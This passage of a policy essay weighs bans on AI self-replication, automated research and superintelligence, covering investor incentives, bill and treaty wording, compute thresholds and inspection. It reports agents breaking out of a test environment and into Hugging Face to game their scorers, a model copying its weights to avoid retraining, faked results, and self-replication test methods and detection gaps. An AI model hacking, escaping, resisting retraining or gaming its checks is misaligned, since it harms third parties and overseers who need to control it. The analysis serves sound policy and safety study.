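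Zuckerberg, Suleyman and Altman don't all mean the same thing by "superintelligence". Zuckerberg describes an assistant that helps each person pursue their own goals, and Suleyman wants systems that work within limits and stay under human control. A ban on AI that exceeds human ability across most fields might still allow some of what the two plan to sell, although they would have to stop calling it superintelligence. Such a ban would be harder to reconcile with Altman's aim.

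No company earns revenue from superintelligence yet, and an investor who expects it to become valuable might put it in any of the lower rows of the table. Browne's argument that nobody could control such a system also applies to shareholders, because a company can't collect profits from a machine it can't control. But investors who took this argument seriously probably wouldn't have bought shares, so the current owners are likely to be the people least worried about it.

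### Who would resist a ban

Many owners of AI companies have other reasons to want AI to grow. Amazon and Google each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, several of which sell Anthropic chips or computing, bought another $26 billion of its shares in a private sale. A ban that cut demand for training would hurt them as suppliers and as shareholders. OpenAI's latest investors include the fund manager T. Rowe Price and a group from the United Arab Emirates, and it also wants to sell shares to ordinary savers.

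Anthropic's corporate structure gives outside shareholders little power to make it fight a ban. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the company must balance profit against the interests of the people it affects and its purpose of benefiting humanity. The seven founders control 50.1% of the ordinary votes, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the board. This structure makes it legally easier for Anthropic to accept a loss. But the founders and employees own many shares, so they could lose money too.

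Some of the money has already gone into politics. In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Andreessen Horowitz is also taking part in OpenAI's current fundraising. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger safeguards. The companies and people with the most invested in AI therefore don't all want the same laws.

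OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. A national law might also spare the company from following a different law in each state, so its call is weak evidence that it would accept a ban.

### Slowing down in 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to make AI safer (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate across borders. Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators,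 and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. A few days later, Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both stopped some work by then. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI halted part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, after further incidents, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

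These pauses are good evidence that a company with a trillion-dollar valuation can stop doing something profitable when it is frightened enough. They also didn't obviously ruin any company. OpenAI raised money in November at a valuation 47% higher than in March. It cut the amount it sought from at least $30 billion to $15–20 billion, but Nairametrics links the cut to doubts about infrastructure spending, not to the pauses.

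Companies' own pauses are much weaker evidence that they would accept a ban, because each company chooses when its pause starts, what it covers and when it ends. The outside evaluators are the only part Anthropic committed to on its own, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that it will do the rest only if the whole industry does. In February 2026 Anthropic had already dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

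Amodei made a stronger promise on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". Nobody will know whether Anthropic will keep this promise until doing so would mean losing its place among the leading AI companies.

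A delay would also cost investors far less than a permanent ban. If $700 billion of the illustrative firm's value depends on superintelligence, a permanent ban would cost its investors the full $700 billion. If they want a return of 10% a year, a payoff that arrives two years late is worth about 17% less to them today, so a two-year delay would cost them about $120 billion. This estimate assumes that every company waits. A firm that waited alone might lose its customers to a rival and never get the payoff, which would explain why Amodei wants the industry to coordinate.

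The wording of a ban could therefore change how hard investors fight it. In its statement, AI Safety Connect asks for a limit on recursive self-improvement that would lift once researchers can show that a system is safe. An investor who expects the safety problem to be solved soon would see a ban like this as a delay. An investor who thinks the problem will take thirty years, or has no solution, would see it as little different from a permanent ban.

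## How far self-replication and superintelligence have already been developed

No army or company depends on self-replicating AI or superintelligence, which helps the case for a ban. The case would be stronger still if nobody had developed these capabilities yet. For self-replication, that claim was fair in 2023 but has become hard to defend.

### Four degrees of existence

A capability can exist to different degrees, as self-driving cars show. A car that can stay in its lane and brake for an obstacle has some of the **component skills** of driving itself. A car that completes a lap of a closed track without help has achieved **success in a controlled test**, and one that drives itself across a city has achieved **success in real conditions**. A taxi company that sends out such cars every day has put them into **routine use**. Moving from one degree to the next can take months or decades.

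A ban on a capability comes before its development only if AI systems still lack most of the skills it requires. Once a system has passed a controlled test of the capability, a ban can still prevent its use, but somebody already knows how to build it.

The IDAIS red line concerns copying without human approval, but in most tests a researcher tells the model to copy itself. These tests measure whether a model can copy itself, and provide much less evidence about whether it would try unprompted.

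### What tests of self-replication have found

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures the skills an AI system would need to copy itself. The system would have to obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), find or buy computing power, start the copy there and keep it running. The institute's tests include passing a financial firm's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across eleven such tests. By the summer of 2025, two models were succeeding more than 60% of the time.

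The institute ran the tests in a closed environment, using simulated payment firms and cloud providers where it could. It judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The best models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install a copy of themselves and keep it running. A real attempt would also have to complete every stage in order without anyone noticing. If each of four stages independently worked 60% of the time, the whole sequence would work only about 13% of the time.

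The AI Security Institute designed these tests to rule self-replication out, since a model that fails the component tasks probably can't copy itself. A model could pass them all and still not manage the whole process. The rise to 60% therefore weakened one of the better reasons for thinking that self-replication wasn't possible in 2025, but didn't prove that it was.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in 2025 that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could copy themselves without human help, including some small enough to run on a personal computer. The test was controlled but very easy. Critics objected that the models had done little more than copy files and start programs, and that the statistics had gaps. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes one Fudan result in which a model succeeded 70% of the time,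 and notes that the researchers had given it direct access to the target computer.

Air and colleagues, who work at the safety group Palisade Research in California, set a harder test. Their agents had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, install a language model on it and get that model to answer questions. The results for two families of commercial models were:

| Model | Released | Refused | Produced a working copy when it did not refuse |
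|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 43 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 42 of 127 | 0 of 85 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

The researchers had the agents install Qwen, an open Chinese model, rather than copy themselves, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' weights on company servers that the models can't reach. To copy itself, Claude would first have to steal its weights from Anthropic.

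Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have copied themselves in experiments. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single data-centre chip that rents for a dollar or two an hour, produced a working copy of itself in 16 of the 48 attempts that it did not refuse. In another experiment, the model was given one instruction at the start and spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

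The older models mostly failed after they had broken in. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 attempts but got a copy running in only two. Most of the improvement since then has been in moving large files, installing software and getting it to work, which are ordinary jobs for a coding assistant. This is good evidence for the critics' view that companies will produce self-replication as a by-product of improving what they already sell.

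The test is weaker evidence about the real internet. Each server had a single simple flaw and no defences, and the researchers told the agent which server to attack. An agent on the real internet would have to find vulnerable machines with powerful enough chips, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main obstacle. They also built a simulator in which Claude Opus 4.6 makes 13,000 copies in twelve hours. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of easy targets, and the researchers call the result an upper limit, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

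Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, likened the test environments to "soft jelly". He thinks a company with even moderate monitoring would notice 100 gigabytes crossing its network each time a model copied itself. Air and colleagues reply that such transfers are routine at firms that run AI, and that a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes while the median company needs ten days to detect an intrusion. O'Reilly's point is strong for an ordinary office network, where nobody moves files of that size, but weaker for a data centre full of AI chips, where a large model would have to go.

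### Smaller models and cheaper machines

A model that could run on household devices would not need a data centre. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes tests of this possibility that Anthropic published in October 2026. The researchers split a small Google model across 15 Android TV boxes, each costing about $55, and it ran, though slowly.

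In a separate test, the researchers told AI models to spread across eight simulated devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but not the full sequence. When earlier copies left notes for later ones, the smaller models' success rate at the set-up step rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84%.

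Anthropic estimates that a small model could match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its past rate. It expects such a model to spread slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days, but to be hard to eliminate.

Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, thinks the tests do not support the warning. He pointed out that the researchers told the programs to spread, launched them with their own software, and left the target machines without passwords. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* confirms that Anthropic removed some security steps. Anthropic also competes with the makers of open models, so it has a commercial reason to stress their dangers. Even if Anthropic's estimate is right, a small model would by then have passed the same simplified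 test, but would still have to cope with real household devices.

Some agents could spread without copying a model. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that agents such as OpenClaw consist of a few text files and some free software, and rely on a language model for reasoning. If that model runs on a company's servers, the agent can set itself up on a new computer by copying only the text files. This is far easier than moving a model's weights, but the copies depend on a company that could cut them off.

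AI companies used to treat self-replication as a reason to hold a model back, but have loosened those rules as models have improved at it. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety policy originally required stricter safeguards for a model that could replicate autonomously. Anthropic downgraded this threshold to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from that set of thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved self-replication into a research category, so it no longer delays a release.

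There is less evidence that models are inclined to copy themselves. The AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025, though researchers have provoked attempts in artificial settings. In one experiment that Air and colleagues cite, Claude 3 Opus copied its weights in 35–80% of trials after training on documents saying that its makers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, it did so in 0.5% of trials.

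### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is better evidence of what agents can do in real conditions, because the company's defences were real and nobody had told the agents to attack it. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but according to OpenAI's August technical report, they got onto the internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

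Two researchers from METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and one from the safety group Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of them took part in the attack.

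Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible within the rules, so they looked for ways to fool the software that scored them. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this software worked. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined in anyway.

The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They say they cannot rule out that the model misled them. The number of messages and the fact that the attack happened are therefore more certain than the account of the agents' motives.

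No copying of model weights has come to light. OpenAI's account of the intrusion lists passwords and other credentials, private data and four private code repositories among the things the agents took, but no weights. This doesn't prove that no agent copied a model, and Wijk and colleagues can't settle the matter because they had agreed with OpenAI not to investigate the extent of the security breach.

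The agents ran on OpenAI's computers and sent commands to Hugging Face's machines. So OpenAI could stop them by shutting down its own systems, which it had largely done by 23 July. If the agents had installed working copies of themselves elsewhere, OpenAI would have had to find every copy to stop them.

Moving a model would also have meant transferring much more data than anything OpenAI describes. One agent downloaded a private file of 731 megabytes. The largest Qwen model in Palisade's tests takes up about 119 gigabytes, more than 160 times as much, and OpenAI's own models are probably larger.

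In other respects, the incident should reduce confidence in monitoring. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about an earlier run of the same evaluation, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July. O'Reilly's argument that an ordinary company would notice a self-copying model depends on people acting on alerts.

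The incident also shows that an agent can do something drastic without any urge to survive. These agents broke into another company because it looked useful for getting a passing score. An agent might copy itself for an equally mundane reason, such as needing more time for a task than it was allowed on one computer. This is speculation, but agents have broken rules often enough to make it plausible. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay in their test environments.

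A ban on self-replication would therefore probably come during its development rather than before it. Open models have copied themselves in controlled tests, and closed models have performed some of the necessary steps against a real company. There is no public evidence that an AI model has copied itself across defended computers, and nobody is known to use the ability routinely. A ban would be too late to stop people from building the models that passed Palisade's test, since anyone can already download them, but it could still come before anyone uses the ability.

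### Automated AI research

AI companies have made more practical use of automated research than of self-replication, but automated research is harder for outsiders to measure. Public tests cover its component skills. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes one test in which a model must reproduce the results of a published paper using the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR's tests can measure.

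A model might do well on such tests and still make little difference to the pace of AI research. Anthropic argues that evidence of this effect has to come from inside the companies. This is reasonable, since only the companies can see how their engineers spend their time, but it means they are measuring the effect of their own models.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the share of its own AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision had risen from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. The figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The company found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

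The jump to 26% is consistent with the lack of a doubling in pace. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, the whole project would still take 74% of the original time, so the pace would rise by only about a third. For the pace to double, Claude would have to do half the work instantly, or speed up much of the work that people still lead. This calculation simplifies how a real laboratory works by assuming that the percentages are shares of working time and that each task has to finish before the next begins. Faster programming also does not shorten the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to run.

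OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that by September 2026 it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that a person had to step in during more than half of the system's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

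The companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate such results. Both were seeking investment, so they gained from looking advanced. But a company that reports too much progress may reach a threshold in its own safety policy or encourage governments to step in. Without independent access, outsiders can't tell which incentive influenced the figures more.

In June Anthropic warned that AI would soon be able to improve itself without human involvement, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). That warning was a forecast, and according to the figures from September, people at Anthropic still supervise the work that Claude leads and lead most of the rest themselves.

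Automated AI research already exists if the term includes AI that does a large part of the work under human supervision, which Anthropic's engineers use every day. As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, AI research that needs little or no human direction is still undeveloped. A ban on either kind would come during its development.

### Superintelligence

It is hard to say how close AI is to superintelligence, partly because people define the term differently. If it means AI that exceeds human ability in most fields, a system could qualify and still be poor at some kinds of work. Under Scher and colleagues' stricter definition, a system must be better than people at every cognitive task. Some American officials now use "super intelligence" to mean advanced AI in general.

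AI already exceeds human experts at some narrow tasks. The AI Security Institute found that by 2025 the best models had scored about 60% higher than people with doctorates on its open-ended biology questions. The experts scored only 38%, so such a model would still have got about four in ten questions wrong. Models at that time could find genetic sequences in online databases but struggled to combine them into a complete design.

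That unevenness makes it hard to say how many component skills of superintelligence already exist. Self-replication has a short list of steps that testers can check one by one, but there is no agreed list for superintelligence. A model that outperforms people on a hundred tests may still fail at something no one thought to test. No company has claimed to have a system that meets even the looser definition.

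Most forecasters answer questions about human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and not all of those questions use the same test. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus gave an estimate of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", each based on roughly 1,800 or more forecasts.

For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. It asked about a demanding kind of AGI, one that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median date was 2050, and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, gave 2047. Such a system would probably count as superintelligence under the looser definition, so the experts' date is more relevant to a ban than the phrase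 "human-level" suggests.

Both dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by then that AGI existed. The survey therefore implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), rather than 50%. This figure is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent test results implied its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. But test scores can rise faster than a system's usefulness at work, and the institute's definition requires strong performance in every non-physical occupation.

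The difference between 2032 and 2050 could determine whether there is time to negotiate a treaty. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 without agreeing on one. If talks on superintelligence took as long, they would continue past the Metaculus date of 2032 but end more than a decade before 2050.

A ban adopted now would still come before anyone has built superintelligence. But if automated research speeds up companies' efforts to build it, a treaty that takes effect only after a clear sign of superintelligence might leave inspectors no time to act.

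## Whether a ban can be kept narrow

A company that uses AI to answer customers' letters would lose nothing under a ban on self-replication or superintelligence, unless the ban also covered the software it uses. Avoiding this depends on separability, meaning how well lawyers, engineers and inspectors can tell a banned capability from permitted AI work. Separability varies considerably between capabilities, and a few words in the ban's text can change it.

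### The wording of four proposals

The scientists who met in Beijing for IDAIS in 2024 wanted to rule out any system that could "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The *Global Call* gives the example of a ban on "AI systems capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". It credits this to a consensus of Chinese and American scientists, but it adds "significantly", which lets small improvements through, and omits "and assistance".

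Suppose a company authorises its models to do a year of AI research and reads the results at the end. The Call's wording would seem to allow this because somebody explicitly authorised it, while the Beijing wording would forbid it because nobody assisted. The Call's omission of assistance matters because research with so little human direction is what many advocates most want to stop. But the Beijing version doesn't define assistance, and an Anthropic engineer who reads and approves code that Claude wrote has arguably assisted.

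Both texts exempt copying that a person has approved, but this does little to protect ordinary business if the ban is on a *capability*. A model that can copy itself with its owner's permission also has the skill to do so without permission. In one experiment, the open model Qwen3.6-27B spread across four countries because a researcher told it to, and it would have needed no further training to do the same without being told. Read literally, both texts cover any model with this skill, including some that anyone can download.

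Drafters could avoid this by defining an "AI system" as the model together with the controls around it. A model on a locked server, with monitoring software and no means of paying for computers, may be unable to copy itself even if it could do so without these controls. A company could then comply by maintaining good controls, and its customers would notice no difference. Makers of open-weight models could not comply this way, since whoever downloads the weights chooses the controls.

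Scher and colleagues' draft treaty prohibits AI training runs above a set number of computing operations and requires approval for smaller ones. It also restricts research "that advances toward artificial superintelligence or endangers the agreement's verifiability".

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026 (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard). They changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Early in the month, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposed to ban systems whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range of domains", as well as systems that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. By 23 September, the sponsors defined superintelligence as "an AI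 that exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

The earlier definition might have outlawed products already on sale. Today's best models arguably match people at translation, programming, legal drafting and exam questions, which is a broad range by most standards. The later definition is much harder to meet. Both versions separately cover any system capable of disempowering humanity.

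News summaries have blurred these differences. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the target as a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", but omits the words "most domains", so the description could fit a chess program. A press release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to "machines humans cannot control". But neither of the sponsors' definitions exempts systems that humans can control, so a company that built a superintelligence and kept it under control would still violate the ban.

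Reporters also disagree about how the bill treats systems approaching superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it would ban systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans or modify their own functions. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that an official summary lists self-modification only as a warning sign. The Standard writes that the bill would "restrict" systems that could help create superintelligence. A ban on such systems would affect companies selling AI far more seriously than a watch list would.

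### Outcomes and precursors

A ban on an outcome, such as AI that outperforms people in most fields, would not affect today's products but may take effect too late. Developers can't be sure what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, and Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. A company could therefore start a lawful training run and end up with a prohibited system. Sanders and Casar would have a new federal agency supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence", which assumes that the agency could still destroy such a system once it existed.

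An outcome ban may also deter work that it doesn't prohibit. The Standard reports that people who recklessly breach certain provisions of the Act could go to prison for up to 20 years. Under the sponsors' early summary, companies could face the "corporate death penalty". An executive who can't tell exactly where "most domains" begins will stay well short of it, and may cancel projects that the law would have allowed. Some advocates would welcome that, but it weakens the assurance that a ban on superintelligence affects nothing else.

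A precursor ban prohibits abilities that a system would probably show before it reached the forbidden outcome. Such a ban is hard to keep narrow because useful products have some of the same abilities. If Roll Call's account is right, a court might have to decide whether a chatbot that writes convincing dialogue for a con artist can "deceive humans". A programming agent that writes itself a new tool and saves it for the next job has, in a sense, modified its own functions.

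Careful drafting could remove some of this overlap. The Beijing statement's red line on deception covers only systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they are likely or able to cross one of the other red lines. It would allow a chatbot used by a novelist. But the narrower wording is harder to test, because examiners have to establish that a system is hiding something from them.

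For self-replication, there is almost no choice left between banning the outcome and banning its precursors, because some models can already replicate themselves in controlled tests. A ban could still cover either the ability, which would include existing models, or only the act of unapproved copying, which would leave those models legal. For automated AI research, companies already sell and use the precursor, an AI that programs well. The choice is hardest for superintelligence, because waiting for the outcome would be most dangerous and nobody has agreed on a list of precursors.

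### What the computing thresholds would cover

Lawmakers have tried to avoid defining capabilities directly by using proxy thresholds, which rely on measurable stand-ins for a capability. The usual proxy is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, without a theory of intelligence.

The Act's pause covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit new training above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of that threshold, and require approval and monitoring for training between 10²² and 10²⁴.

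The table applies both rules to new training runs the same size as those of some well-known models. The figures for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B are estimates from Scher and colleagues. The GPT-3 figure is based on details OpenAI published, and the other two are estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models.

| Model | Operations used in training | Under the Act's pause | Under the draft treaty |
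|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (predicts protein shapes) | 3 × 10²¹ | Allowed | Allowed |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | Allowed | Needs approval and monitoring |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | Allowed | Prohibited |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ | Allowed | Prohibited |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | Paused | Prohibited |

Specialised scientific models can be very small by these standards, which supports Casar's claim that his bill would leave room for medical breakthroughs. But by June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 general-purpose models at roughly GPT-4's scale, so the Act's pause would affect many companies' ordinary product lines, not only a laboratory on the verge of superintelligence. The draft treaty would go further. Dodge and Hochberg cite a report that DeepSeek-R1 cost less than $6 million to train, so a medium-sized firm could be subject to its prohibition.

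Neither proposal would shut down the services people use now. Scher and colleagues want to allow continued use of current AI, and the Act, as The Standard describes it, would stop companies from deploying unreleased systems. But the Act would also forbid anyone to train, modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, often to suit a particular customer. A hospital could keep the model it had but might not be able to adapt it to its own records. Unless the law made an exception for repairs, a company that discovered a dangerous flaw might have to leave it in place or withdraw the model.

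The pause would end once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its rules. Stan reports that any company building or selling advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. The Act therefore combines a fairly narrow permanent ban with a broad temporary one, followed by licensing. Its supporters can truthfully say that they want to outlaw only superintelligence for good, but opponents can fairly object that the Act would also interrupt the development of commercial AI.

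Computing thresholds suit superintelligence better than self-replication. A common rule of thumb estimates the computation used to train a model by multiplying its number of weights by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training data, and then by six. Qwen3.6-27B has 27 billion weights. If its makers trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the amount they reported for their Qwen3 models in 2025, the total would be about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. That would put Qwen3.6-27B, which has copied itself in tests, below the Act's threshold, while many larger models that cannot or will not copy themselves would be above it.

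### What an inspector can see

Dodge and Hochberg object that one model serves lawful and harmful ends with "no inspectable change in inventory", a problem that even a perfectly drafted ban would face. An inspector can look for extra missiles, but a file of model weights is the same whether its owner uses it to write contracts or to attack a bank. Dodge and Hochberg add that the things that matter in AI competition, such as weights, engineers and hours of chip time, are hard to inspect or cap.

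They are right about uses, and an inspector outside a data centre can't see whether a model can copy itself either. A tester could find out by running the model in a closed environment, as Palisade did. But the owner, who guards the model closely, would have to admit that it existed and give the tester access.

The objection is weaker against limits on training, because large training runs need a lot of specialised hardware. A rough calculation of how much assumes that each Nvidia H100 chip works at about half its rated speed, performing 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The prices are based on Scher and colleagues' figure of about $500,000 for sixteen such chips in 2025.

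| Size of training run | Chips needed to finish in 100 days | Price of those chips | Time on sixteen chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² (draft treaty, approval needed) | 2 or 3 | under $100,000 | 2 weeks |
| 10²⁴ (draft treaty, prohibited) | about 230 | $7 million | 4 years |
| 10²⁵ (the Act's pause) | about 2,300 | $72 million | 40 years |
| 2 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4's scale) | about 4,600 | $145 million | 79 years |

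A lower threshold stops development sooner but is harder to enforce. Thousands of chips can be traced through orders, deliveries and electricity bills, but 230 would fit in an ordinary office building. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit anyone from keeping more than sixteen H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Someone with sixteen chips could break the approval rule in two weeks but would need about four years to reach the prohibited level.

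Scher and colleagues' draft relies on intelligence agencies and police to find existing chips by tracing supply chains, watching power consumption, inspecting sites at short notice and listening to whistleblowers. Inspectors at monitored sites would then check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. At first this would require continuous physical access, though they hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do much of the checking. The arrangement is plausible for chips made in a few known factories, but it would intrude on much lawful business, since inspectors would also be present in data centres that serve banks and hospitals.

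Dodge and Hochberg also rely on the visibility of hardware, since their plan to keep advanced chips from rivals would fail if nobody could track the chips. Their position isn't contradictory, because verifying a treaty requires knowing what happens inside a foreign data centre, while refusing to sell a chip does not. They also describe how poorly the present controls work. Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking to use such chips through cloud services. This evidence counts against their own plan as well as against a treaty.

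Better algorithms are a bigger long-term problem for verification than smuggling. *The Closing Window* cites figures showing that they cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Sixteen H100s running for a year perform about 2.5 × 10²³ operations, one seventy-ninth of GPT-4's scale. A hidden cluster of that size could match a model that takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations today after four years if the factor is 3, or after about thirteen months if it is 60. The cluster would draw about 11 kilowatts, as much as four or five electric ovens, so nobody would find it from its power use.

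The calculation shows that a fixed threshold permits more capable models every year. Verification would not suddenly fail after four years, or thirteen months, because the leading models of 2026 use far more computing than GPT-4 did, and hiding a GPT-4-class model would not give anyone superintelligence.

Governments could respond by lowering the threshold. The Act lets the head of the new department adjust it annually, and at the slower rate of progress it would have to fall from 10²⁵ to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ after one year just to cover the same capabilities. The ban would then cover new models the size of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which fall below the original threshold. After two years, the threshold would be close to the one in the draft treaty. A ban based on computing can therefore stay effective only if it keeps expanding to smaller and cheaper models.

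The other response is to slow progress in algorithms. Scher and colleagues want to restrict some machine-learning research and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. If this worked, the threshold could stay where it was for longer. But if a university researcher finds a way to train a medical model with half the computing, the same method could be used to train a dangerous one. Scher and colleagues call their restrictions narrowly targeted, and their purpose is narrow, but they would probably limit what people may study and publish more than any other part of the treaty.

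### Distinguishability and integration

Arms control has worked for some technologies with both peaceful and military uses, but not others. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain the difference with two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and integration is how deeply it is built into armed forces and the civilian economy.

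When a technology's civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors need to see more to detect cheating. Such access is riskier for a country if the technology is used throughout its industry and military, because inspectors also learn unrelated secrets. Cooperation is hardest when a technology has both problems, because together they worsen the trade-off between catching cheats and protecting secrets that has hampered earlier weapons treaties. A technology with only one of these problems may still be manageable. For example, the same machines enrich uranium for reactors and for bombs, but they are in a small number of plants, which inspectors can watch without touring the rest of a country's industry.

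Vaynman and Volpe compare military with civilian uses, but the proposed AI bans separate forbidden from permitted systems, and both may be civilian. Vaynman and Volpe's two properties are still useful if distinguishability means how easily an inspector can tell a forbidden system from a permitted one.

A ban on the ability to **self-replicate** does badly on both counts. Every company that sells a programming agent is trying to improve the skills that copying requires. A ban on the act of self-replication is easier to police, because an unapproved copy has to run somewhere, and a cloud company can ask who is paying for the computer and who authorised the program. Copies on household devices and hacked machines would escape that check, so it would work best against the largest models.

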